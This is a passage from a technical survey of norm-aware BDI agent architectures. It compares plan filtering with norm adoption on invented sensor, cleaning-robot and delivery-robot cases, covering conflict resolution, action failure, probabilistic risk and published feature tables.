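The program discards the two empty copies and keeps the others, so deploying the sensor is still forbidden on two strips at the sides. Keeping the copies separate also avoids the error in ν-BDI's early labelling rule, which required a value to be both below and above a forbidden range.

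When norms conflict, a policy determines which one prevails. Under *lex posterior*, it is the newer norm, and under *lex superior*, it is the norm from the higher authority. If no policy applies, the program curtails the norm it is adding.

In the sensor example, the agent could have obeyed both norms by deploying the sensor at (30, 10), which is inside the obligation's area and outside the prohibition's. The test still reports a conflict because Vasconcelos and colleagues simplify their discussion by reading the variables as "for all positions", although they note that obligations normally require only some position. Under that normal reading, curtailing the prohibition is unnecessary and permits deployments that would otherwise be forbidden.

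Curtailment can also require a lot of memory. If a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms, each with *c* constraints, the worst case produces *cⁿ* copies of the new norm. With ten existing norms and four constraints each, that is more than a million copies. Curtailing the ten existing norms instead would produce at most 40. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely and suggest setting an upper bound or dividing the norms among separate activities.

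When the obligation is withdrawn, the prohibition should recover its full area. The program keeps a history so that it can go back to the set of norms from before the obligation arrived and add all the later norms again, which can also take exponential time. Because the program rechecks every remaining norm, it avoids the kind of mistake that plan suppression makes with overlapping prohibitions.

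### Conflicts between differently named actions

Norms can conflict even if they name different actions. In a rescue example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, a commander must evacuate stranded workers from position (40, 50), but flying helicopters is forbidden because of bad weather. The words "evacuate" and "fly" do not unify. The program detects the conflict only because a programmer has supplied a rule that evacuating involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter and lifting people out. It applies the obligation to these three actions and compares each with the prohibition.

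If the prohibition is narrowed to exempt this flight, the commander may fly to (40, 50) and every other flight remains forbidden. The norms are then consistent, but the weather is still as dangerous. The commander could instead ask another team to fly, which would require an exception to a ban on sharing intelligence. Vasconcelos and colleagues intend the program to present such alternatives to people, who then decide.

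The program works on a shared record of everyone's norms, so curtailing a norm changes the official rule. An agent that curtailed only its private copy would still face a sanction under the original.

More recent work still looks for ways to choose among conflicting norms. Joyce (2025), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, aims to keep the most important and relevant ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that the argumentation approach basically treats norms like arguments, and a preferred norm "attacks" the one it conflicts with. In the version they describe, the losing norm is dropped completely, whereas curtailment preserves part of it.

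### Checking whether any compliant option remains

NoA leaves the norms as they are and asks whether the agent can still fulfil an obligation without breaking another norm. Kollingbaum and colleagues call a plan *p* consistent if it meets three conditions:

- *p* ∉ T_F: the plan is not itself a forbidden action.
- S_F ∩ effects(*p*) = ∅: it brings about no forbidden state.
- S_O ∩ neg_effects(*p*) = ∅: it undoes no state that the agent is obliged to achieve.

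The agent applies this test to every plan that would fulfil the obligation. The obligation is strongly consistent if all pass, weakly consistent if at least one does, and inconsistent if none does. The sensor obligation is weakly consistent, and nobody has to change a norm.

The levels also show what a negotiation has to achieve. The research facility's obligation to analyse a company's data is inconsistent, because the free service would publish the data and the commercial one would exceed the budget. If the company raises the budget, the obligation becomes weakly consistent and the facility can fulfil it. If the company also lifts the confidentiality rule, the obligation becomes strongly consistent, but the facility doesn't need this to do the analysis.

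Tufiş and Ganascia extend the test to the agent's intentions. Suppose the robot intends to leave the lobby floor dry for a reception and receives an obligation to clean it. Mopping would wet the floor but vacuuming would not, so the obligation is weakly consistent with the robot's intention.

Their printed formula doesn't match this rule, because it rejects any new plan that shares an effect with an intended one. If the robot already intended to clean the lobby, it would treat an obligation to clean the lobby as inconsistent with that intention. The formula should compare the intended effects with the states that the new plan would undo, as in the accompanying text.

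The agent uses its beliefs to determine whether the norm is active and to rank the consequences when it finds a conflict. It forms the largest sets of actions that it can carry out without contradiction, and rejects the set with the worst consequence. For example, R781's designers have forbidden it to love a baby, so the mother's order to love Travis creates a conflict. R781 can either love, feed and heal Travis, or obey the prohibition. It chooses the first because a programmer has given it the belief that withholding love has worse consequences.

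That belief determines the outcome, so the example shows how the agent applies a ranking but not how it could obtain a good one. Comparing worst consequences also ignores how likely they are. *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (Tufiş and Ganascia, 2014) reports an implementation of the scenario on Jadex, a platform for BDI agents, but no evaluation.

### When an action fails

The search for forbidden states, N-2APL's check of plans against prohibitions, NoA's consistency test and ν-BDI's simulation all rely on a programmer's description of effects.

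One missing effect of an action can change the agent's choice. In the flood example, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. If the programmer left out this effect, the simulation would never activate the ban on evacuating people to area 2. Instances 1, 2 and 4 would then tie with a score of 1, although instances 1 and 2 send people into danger.

Even a correct description only covers what happens when the action works. Suppose the floor of room 3 is wet, which makes vacuuming there forbidden until it is dry. The robot considers this plan:

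```
+!dry_clean(Room) : true <- blow_dry(Room); vacuum(Room).
```

In simulation the plan complies with the norm. If the dryer runs but leaves the floor wet, the result is different:

| Step | In the simulation | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| `blow_dry(room3)` | The floor is dry and the ban expires | The floor is wet and the ban stays in force |
| `vacuum(room3)` | Allowed | A violation |

Here the more cautious search for forbidden actions would have prevented the violation.

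Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed because existing BDI architectures have no probabilistic model of failure. They also evaluate each plan as though it ran alone. If a second intention led the robot to mop the room between the two steps, vacuuming would break the norm even if the dryer worked.

A programmer can reduce both risks by moving the sensitive action into a subgoal, a technique that Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest for actions whose preconditions depend on earlier steps:

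```
+!dry_clean(Room) : true <- blow_dry(Room); !vacuum_dry(Room).
+!vacuum_dry(Room) : dry(Room) <- vacuum(Room).
```

The robot now checks its beliefs again just before vacuuming. If it has sensed that the floor is still wet, it has no applicable plan and the goal fails without a violation. This works only if the robot believes its sensors rather than the dryer's expected effect. The programmer also has to foresee which steps need the extra check.

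### Probabilities and planning

An agent could also allow for failure when it chooses a plan, by multiplying the weight of each violation by its probability. Criado and colleagues' fireman does something similar with degrees of belief. Suppose the dryer fails one time in ten, vacuuming the room is worth 3, and sweeping it is worth 1 and breaks no norm. With a violation weight of 10, drying and vacuuming scores 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the robot chooses it. With a weight of 30, the score falls to 0 and the robot sweeps.

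This calculation requires someone to estimate the probabilities, and it fits ranking better than strict filtering. Almost every plan has some chance of violating a norm, so a filter that rejected every possible violation would leave the agent with very few plans. The designer would have to choose an acceptable risk, and small risks add up. If the robot runs 100 plans that each have an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

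The agent could also build new plans. When the dryer breaks, a planner could combine opening a window, waiting and vacuuming, even if nobody had written that plan. *Norm-Aware Planning* (Panagiotidi and Vazquez-Salceda, 2011) takes norms into account while the agent generates a plan, instead of checking the plan afterwards. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) uses norms that change over time to guide planning in settings that include people.

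Planning takes more computation than using a plan library, and *Planning in a Normative System* describes working out the normative consequences of newly generated behaviour as a much harder problem than working out those of a plan library. Ten possible actions, for example, give a million sequences of six steps, although a good planner avoids examining most of them. A planner also relies on descriptions of actions, so the programmer's mistakes in those descriptions can carry over into a plan that nobody has read.

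Replanning may also come too late. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer point out that carrying out even part of a plan can lead to foreseeable violations, so they have the agent reconsider its goals during planning. For example, a robot that must leave a room dry by nine o'clock should consider that the dryer is unreliable before it starts mopping at 8:50.

### Missing beliefs

Because AgentSpeak treats a missing belief as false, the robot behaves as though there were no meetings whenever the booking system goes offline.

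The programmer can reverse this default by replacing the condition `not meeting(Room)` with `free(Room)`, so that the robot needs positive evidence that a room is free before it vacuums. During an outage, it then does not vacuum any room. This prevents noise in meetings, but the robot may miss its cleaning deadlines, so the better default depends on which norm matters more. n-BDI avoids this all-or-nothing choice by using graded beliefs. An outside monitor may catch some of the agent's mistakes, but it can also have incomplete information.

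### Wrong estimates of time and cost

Suppose the main review really takes six hours. The reviewer finishes it at hour 9 and the review for workshop B at hour 11, so both are an hour late. With the correct estimate, the algorithm would have dropped the main review and kept both workshop reviews, finishing them at hours 5 and 7. If the reviewer notices the mistake at hour 7, it can still finish the review for workshop B on time, but the deadline for workshop A has passed. Longer estimates would be safer, but they would make the reviewer turn down work it could have finished on time.

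Errors in priorities do less harm when the agent uses only the order of the priorities. An N-2APL agent makes the same choice whether a sanction is slightly or vastly worse than missing a goal. In ν-BDI, a small error can change the choice when two scores are close. Securing area 1 has an extra value of 3, so the agent sends people to the unsafe area if the violation weight is 2.9 but not if it is 3.1.

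### Access to the agent's program

Someone also has to be able to install these methods. They require different kinds of access:

| Method | What the designer has to change |
|---|---|
| Plan suppression and norm adoption (2009) | Add actions that read and change the agent's plans and intentions |
| N-2APL and N-Jason | Change how the interpreter chooses and schedules plans |
| ν-BDI | Add norm updates and simulation to the decision cycle |
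| Complying and violating plans (2026) | Add plans, beliefs and conditions to the agent's own program |

The 2026 method from Winikoff and colleagues needs the least access to the agent, but a building manager who rents a cleaning robot with closed software may not have even that much. The manager can still lock the meeting room or fine the rental company.

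## Plan filtering and norm adoption compared on the same cases

Plan filtering takes options away from an agent, while norm adoption gives it something to do. An invented delivery robot shows where this difference matters. The robot carries parcels from a store to an office. The short route goes through a workshop, and the long route crosses a yard whose gate is sometimes locked. Its library holds four plans:

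```
d1:  +!deliver(P) : true        <- pick_up(P); enter(workshop); enter(office); put_down(P).
d2:  +!deliver(P) : gate_open   <- pick_up(P); cross(yard); enter(office); put_down(P).
r1:  +!reported   : radio_works <- send(report).
r2:  +!reported   : true        <- enter(workshop); use_terminal(report).
```

If several plans are applicable, the robot takes the first one in the list. It has accepted two norms. It must stay out of the workshop while someone is welding there, and it must report to the front desk by noon:

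⟨F enter(workshop), welding, welding_over, n4⟩

⟨O reported, shift_begun, noon, n5⟩

During welding, a robot that uses pure filtering cannot select a plan that contains `enter(workshop)`, and it drops any intention that still contains that step. It derives no goals from norms. None of the four plans has a variable for the room, so filtering whole plans and filtering plan instances give the same result here.

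Under pure adoption, the robot keeps all its plans and turns both norms into goals. It posts the goal `!reported` when its shift begins. The prohibition becomes a goal of being outside the workshop during welding, so whenever the robot is inside then, it leaves by the door ahead of it. It does not use this goal to reject plans in advance, because that would be filtering.

| Case | Pure filtering | Pure adoption |
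|---|---|---|
| 1. Parcel to deliver, welding, gate open | Delivers through the yard, no violation | Delivers through the workshop, violates the prohibition |
| 2. Parcel to deliver, welding, gate locked | Does not deliver, no violation | Delivers through the workshop, violates the prohibition |
| 3. Report due, radio works, no goal of reporting | Never reports, violates the obligation | Reports by radio, no violation |
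| 4. Report due, radio broken, welding until noon | Never reports, violates the obligation | Enters the workshop and violates the prohibition, may or may not report |
| 5. Welding begins when the robot has picked up a parcel under d1 | Stops with the parcel, no violation | Delivers through the workshop, violates the prohibition |

The outcome of Case 4 is uncertain under adoption because the two adopted goals conflict. Once the robot is in the workshop, one intention is to use the terminal and the other is to leave. If the robot happens to leave before using the terminal, it fails to report and violates both norms.

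Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 agent combines the two methods. It produces the same result as filtering in cases 1, 2 and 5, and the same result as adoption in case 3. In case 4 it posts the goal of reporting, but it has suppressed r2, so the goal fails and the agent violates the obligation. A prohibition therefore takes precedence over an obligation whenever the two conflict in this way, even if the robot would get a small fine for entering the workshop and lose its job for missing the report. An N-2APL agent would compare the two priorities and use r2 if the obligation to report had the higher one.

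A ν-BDI agent would miss the report in case 3, even though it takes obligations into account. It scores plans only in response to an event, and Meneguzzi and colleagues' algorithms never turn an obligation into an event. The agent would prefer a delivery plan that also sent a report, but if nobody requests a delivery, it does nothing. A programmer would have to add a plan that posts the goal of sending the report.

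### When a norm changes halfway through a plan

The later systems also have trouble with case 5. A ν-BDI agent updates its norms on every cycle but evaluates a plan only when choosing it, so the robot carries out the remaining steps and walks into the workshop during welding. In the transition rules that Alechina and colleagues give for N-2APL, a new prohibition goes into the agent's store of events, and the agent reruns its scheduler when it next tries to adopt a plan. If no new plan comes up before the robot reaches the workshop, the robot goes in. A programmer could fix both systems by making the agent recheck its current intentions whenever a norm changes.

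van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, avoid the problem by testing every single step against the norms the agent has adopted. Their robot would stop at the workshop door. But this test looks only one step ahead, to save computation, and they acknowledge that it cannot always prevent conflicts between norms. Suppose the robot may enter a corridor whose door locks behind it and whose only other exit leads into the workshop. Each step is harmless until the robot is trapped. An agent that simulated the whole plan beforehand would have seen this coming.

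If welding begins when the robot is already in the workshop, a filter that checks only the remaining steps of d1 lets the robot continue to the office, while one that checks the original plan drops the intention and leaves the robot there in the workshop.

### Whether filtering restricts an agent more than the norm requires

Meneguzzi and colleagues object that earlier architectures limit an agent's autonomy more than the norms alone require. Applied to filtering, the argument has three premises:

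1. A norm requires an agent to give up only behaviour that would violate it.
2. A filter makes certain plans unavailable.
3. The agent could have used some of those plans without violating the norm.

It follows that the filter takes away more than the norm requires.

The third premise is clearly true when an agent suppresses whole plans. In the earlier example, a ban on one room stopped the robot's deliveries to every room. The usual reply is that the argument applies to agents that suppress whole plans, not to those that filter out individual instances of a plan.

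This reply is mostly right, but an instance filter can still remove too much when a norm is about to expire. Suppose the robot needs ten minutes to reach the workshop and the welder will finish in five. The robot could then use d1 without a violation, but simulating the plan does not show this, because the simulation includes only the effects of the robot's own actions, not the end of the welding. To keep d1 available, the robot would need to know the welder's schedule.

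People can also reject the first premise. Winikoff and colleagues regard norms as flexible constraints whose fundamental feature is that agents can violate them. Their example is people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. On this view, an agent subject to a norm with a sanction can choose to comply or accept the sanction, and even a perfectly accurate filter removes that choice. Meneguzzi and colleagues concede that their own strict setting, which prevents every foreseeable violation, stops the agent from overriding a norm even when that is the only way to achieve a goal, as in case 2.

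One complaint about filtering is that it blocks harmless behaviour, and another is that it prevents agents from making exceptions. Better filtering answers only the first. An agent's designer must decide whether it should be able to make exceptions.

Meneguzzi and colleagues raise the same objection to NoA, a form of norm adoption that they describe as replacing an agent's goals with fulfilling norms. A delivery robot built that way would deliver parcels only because it was obliged to. The objection is weaker against the 2009 method, which lets the robot keep its own goals.

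### Whether adoption can guarantee compliance

The corresponding argument against adoption also has three premises:

1. Adopting an obligation affects what an agent does only by giving it a goal.
2. The agent may postpone or drop that goal in favour of another, and its plans may fail.
3. If the agent has not achieved the goal by the deadline, it violates the obligation.

An agent can therefore adopt an obligation and still violate it. For example, if the robot starts a fifteen-minute delivery at 11:50 and finishes one intention before starting the next, it sends its report at 12:05.

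All three premises are true, but priorities reduce the problem. Alechina and colleagues observe that a social N-2APL agent, which ranks its obligations above its own goals, will discharge all of them "provided it has feasible plans to achieve them". A social robot would have reported before starting the delivery. A selfish agent may not discharge all of its obligations even when it has feasible plans, and in the worst case it incurs every sanction in the system.

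However, the proviso about feasible plans excludes many cases. Suppose that at 11:45 the robot has to report and to inspect a fire door, both by noon. Each job takes ten minutes, and the robot can't do both at once. Either is feasible alone, but there isn't time for both in fifteen minutes, so the robot violates one obligation even if it gives up all its own goals. The proviso also excludes case 4 if the prohibition ranks at least as high as the report. And a feasible plan may still fail when the robot carries it out.

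Filtering also has a limit, because it can prevent only the violations that show up in the plan descriptions. Suppose a delivery plan includes the step `follow(line_3)`, and line 3 is a painted line that runs through the workshop. The filter searches for `enter(workshop)`, finds nothing and leaves the plan available. If the robot then follows the line into the workshop, it violates the prohibition even though the filter worked as designed.

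Even so, filtering has an advantage when the descriptions are accurate, because the agent can comply with a ban on an action by doing nothing. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish weak compliance, which allows an agent to abort its execution to prevent a violation, from strong compliance, which requires its whole infinite run to satisfy the norms. The filtering robot in case 2 complies in roughly the weak sense, since it stays out of the workshop by abandoning its work.

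No agent can be strongly compliant with every set of norms. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework, a strongly compliant agent exists for a set of norms if the set is satisfiable, meaning that some course of behaviour satisfies every norm in it. In case 4, no course of action available to the robot satisfies both norms, so changing the method of enforcement cannot make it comply with both.

The argument against adoption is therefore largely about obligations. Fulfilling an obligation by any method requires a suitable plan, enough time and favorable conditions, whereas an agent can obey a ban on an action by doing nothing. Adoption looks less reliable partly because designers use it for the harder kind of norm. Cases 1 and 5 are a fairer test because they apply both methods to the same prohibition. In these cases, the filtering robot avoids a violation that the adopting robot commits.

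### Choosing once and choosing on each occasion

Winikoff and colleagues criticize the 2009 agent as unable to violate a norm intentionally. This is compatible with the agent's ability to ignore a norm when it arrives, because the two decisions occur at different times.

Suppose the welding lasts all morning and the gate is locked. The robot receives ten parcels, nine with office supplies and one with urgently needed medicine. The result depends on when it can choose:

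| When the robot chooses | Parcels delivered | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, and it accepts the norm | 0 | 0 |
| In advance, and it rejects the norm | 10 | 10 |
| For each parcel | 1, the medicine | 1 |

The 2009 agent can produce either of the first two results but not the third. If it rejects the norm, it doesn't install the plans that would track when the norm is in force, so it breaks the rule ten times without considering it on any of those occasions. Disregarding the norm in this way is different from deciding that one delivery justifies a violation.

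A programmer could get close to the third result by using the 2009 agent's existing procedure for restoring suppressed plans. A plan triggered by an urgent parcel could restore d1 early and suppress it again after the delivery. But then the programmer would be deciding in advance which parcels justify a violation, and the robot would only be applying that decision.

Obligations are a less clear case. Once the 2009 agent has posted `!reported`, its selection functions may favour other goals until noon, in which case it violates a norm it has accepted. But the goal does not record that it came from a norm or what the sanction is, so the agent does not weigh the consequences of neglecting it. Winikoff and colleagues want agents to violate norms knowingly, so their criticism holds in this sense.

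Some designers deliberately separate the decision to adopt a norm from the decision to comply with it. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' architecture, one component decides whether to adopt a norm, an execution mechanism tries to comply with the adopted norms, and a third component handles any violations that still occur. This makes the agent's behaviour easier to analyse, because the execution mechanism is never meant to break an adopted norm. However, the agent needs some way to reopen the adoption decision in time when an unforeseen emergency arises.

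### How far the division of labour is forced

The 2009 method, N-2APL and N-Jason all give the agent something to do when it receives an obligation, and use prohibitions to reject plans. A possible reason is that filtering fails completely in robot case 3, and adoption does badly in cases 1 and 5. But some systems divide the work between filtering and adoption differently.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues apply the same test to both kinds of norm. Their first rule lets the agent take a step that its own program proposes if that step satisfies all the norms. An obligation to report next can work through this rule, because it excludes every other next step. If the robot's program doesn't propose reporting, however, the rule leaves it with nothing to do. A second rule then lets the agent take any action that satisfies the norms, including one its program would never have chosen. So filtering can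 enforce an obligation, but only alongside something that supplies the missing action.

An obligation can also be written as a prohibition on something else. In one example, a rescue robot that has entered a room must message the other agents before it leaves, so the formal rules forbid it from leaving until it has done so. This works well if the robot wants to leave. But the rules also allow it to stay in the room forever without sending anything, because this version of the framework excludes norms that merely require something to happen eventually.

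For the delivery robot, a designer could forbid returning to the charging dock before reporting. The robot would eventually have to report in order to recharge, but it could still miss the noon deadline, because blocking its return to the dock doesn't stop time from passing. The designer could instead forbid every action except reporting, starting at 11:59. This works if the robot can report by radio in one step. If it has to travel to a terminal, the ban must start earlier, and someone has to work out how much earlier. With an adopted goal, the robot can at least start reporting as soon as its shift begins, using its ordinary plans.

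Designers can also turn a prohibition into a goal without making the robot wait for a violation. Winikoff and colleagues replace the forbidden action with the norm's goal, so the agent makes the choice just before it would act and needs no look-ahead.

This suits a ban on phone calls, because an agent can skip a call and continue its journey. It works less well for routes. If the robot reaches the workshop door under d1 and chooses to comply, it does nothing and moves on to the next step, `enter(office)`, which fails because the robot is still outside the workshop. To avoid this, the robot has to prefer d2 from the start, which it may do if the programmer's preferences count the norm's costs against d1. Otherwise d1 fails, and the programmer has to provide a way to recover.

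Plan filtering therefore cannot enforce an obligation when the agent has no reason to do what it requires, because removing plans supplies neither a reason nor the action itself. This is the only case that forces the choice of method. For prohibitions, designers can choose, and filtering is usually the simplest option because the agent already compares plans before acting and only needs to leave some out.

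### The 2026 feature table

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier work in a table of four features: whether an agent can add steps to comply, whether it can violate a norm intentionally, whether it can consider norms when selecting plans, and whether the method works with an unmodified BDI platform. The table's entries include JaCaMo, a framework that combines Jason with a model of organisations, and social commitments, which are promises one agent makes to another.

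| Method | Adds steps | Violates intentionally | Selects plans | Unmodified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan suppression and norm adoption (2009) | No | No | "See text" | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complying and violating plans (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

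This is the designers' own comparison, and the first three columns are the three abilities they set out to provide. Some entries are debatable. N-2APL has a "no" for selecting plans, but an N-2APL robot in case 1 would reject d1 if the prohibition had a high enough priority, and could then adopt d2. JaCaMo has a "yes" for intentional violation, although Winikoff and colleagues say that it only notifies an agent of events such as a new obligation and provides no mechanism for reasoning about norms, so the programmer has to write that reasoning. The 2009 method has a "no", although a programmer could also write the reasoning its agent uses to accept or reject a norm.

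The "no" under adding steps for the 2009 method depends on what counts as a step. If the agent accepts an obligation to have a ticket, it posts a goal and can buy the ticket. But the purchase belongs to a separate intention, so nothing ensures that the agent buys the ticket before boarding the train. In the 2026 method, the purchase is part of the journey.

Adding other columns to the comparison would favour other methods. Lee, Padget and colleagues present N-Jason in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* as a way for agents to comply with norms at run time. A column for norms that arrive at run time would also favour the 2009 method over the 2026 one. ν-BDI would fall in between, because its agents derive specific norms as they run, but the published algorithms keep the set of abstract norms fixed for simplicity. A column for deadlines would favour N-2APL, whose designers note that the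 2009 method does not schedule plans by deadline or consider sanctions.

Meneguzzi and colleagues published their own comparison table in 2015, with columns for the base system, the logic used to write norms and the type of reasoning. In the table, the 2009 method and ν-BDI both extend AgentSpeak and use the same logic, and they differ only in that one reacts to events and the other evaluates states. The table does not show that only one of the two agents can choose to break a norm on a particular occasion.

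Neither table contains measurements. None of the papers that introduced the 2009 method, N-2APL, N-Jason, ν-BDI and the 2026 method compares plan filtering with norm adoption experimentally. The closest experiment is Oren and colleagues' bomb-clearing test, which compares strict compliance with optional violation within one planning method.

A direct experiment would give both kinds of agent the same plan library and the same sequence of norms, then measure violations, failed goals and computing time. The results would depend heavily on the mix of cases. The filtering robot would lose few deliveries if most gates were open, but would stand idle for much of the day if most were locked. The proportion of obligations would matter at least as much, because a robot that only filters will miss every report that its other goals do not happen to produce.
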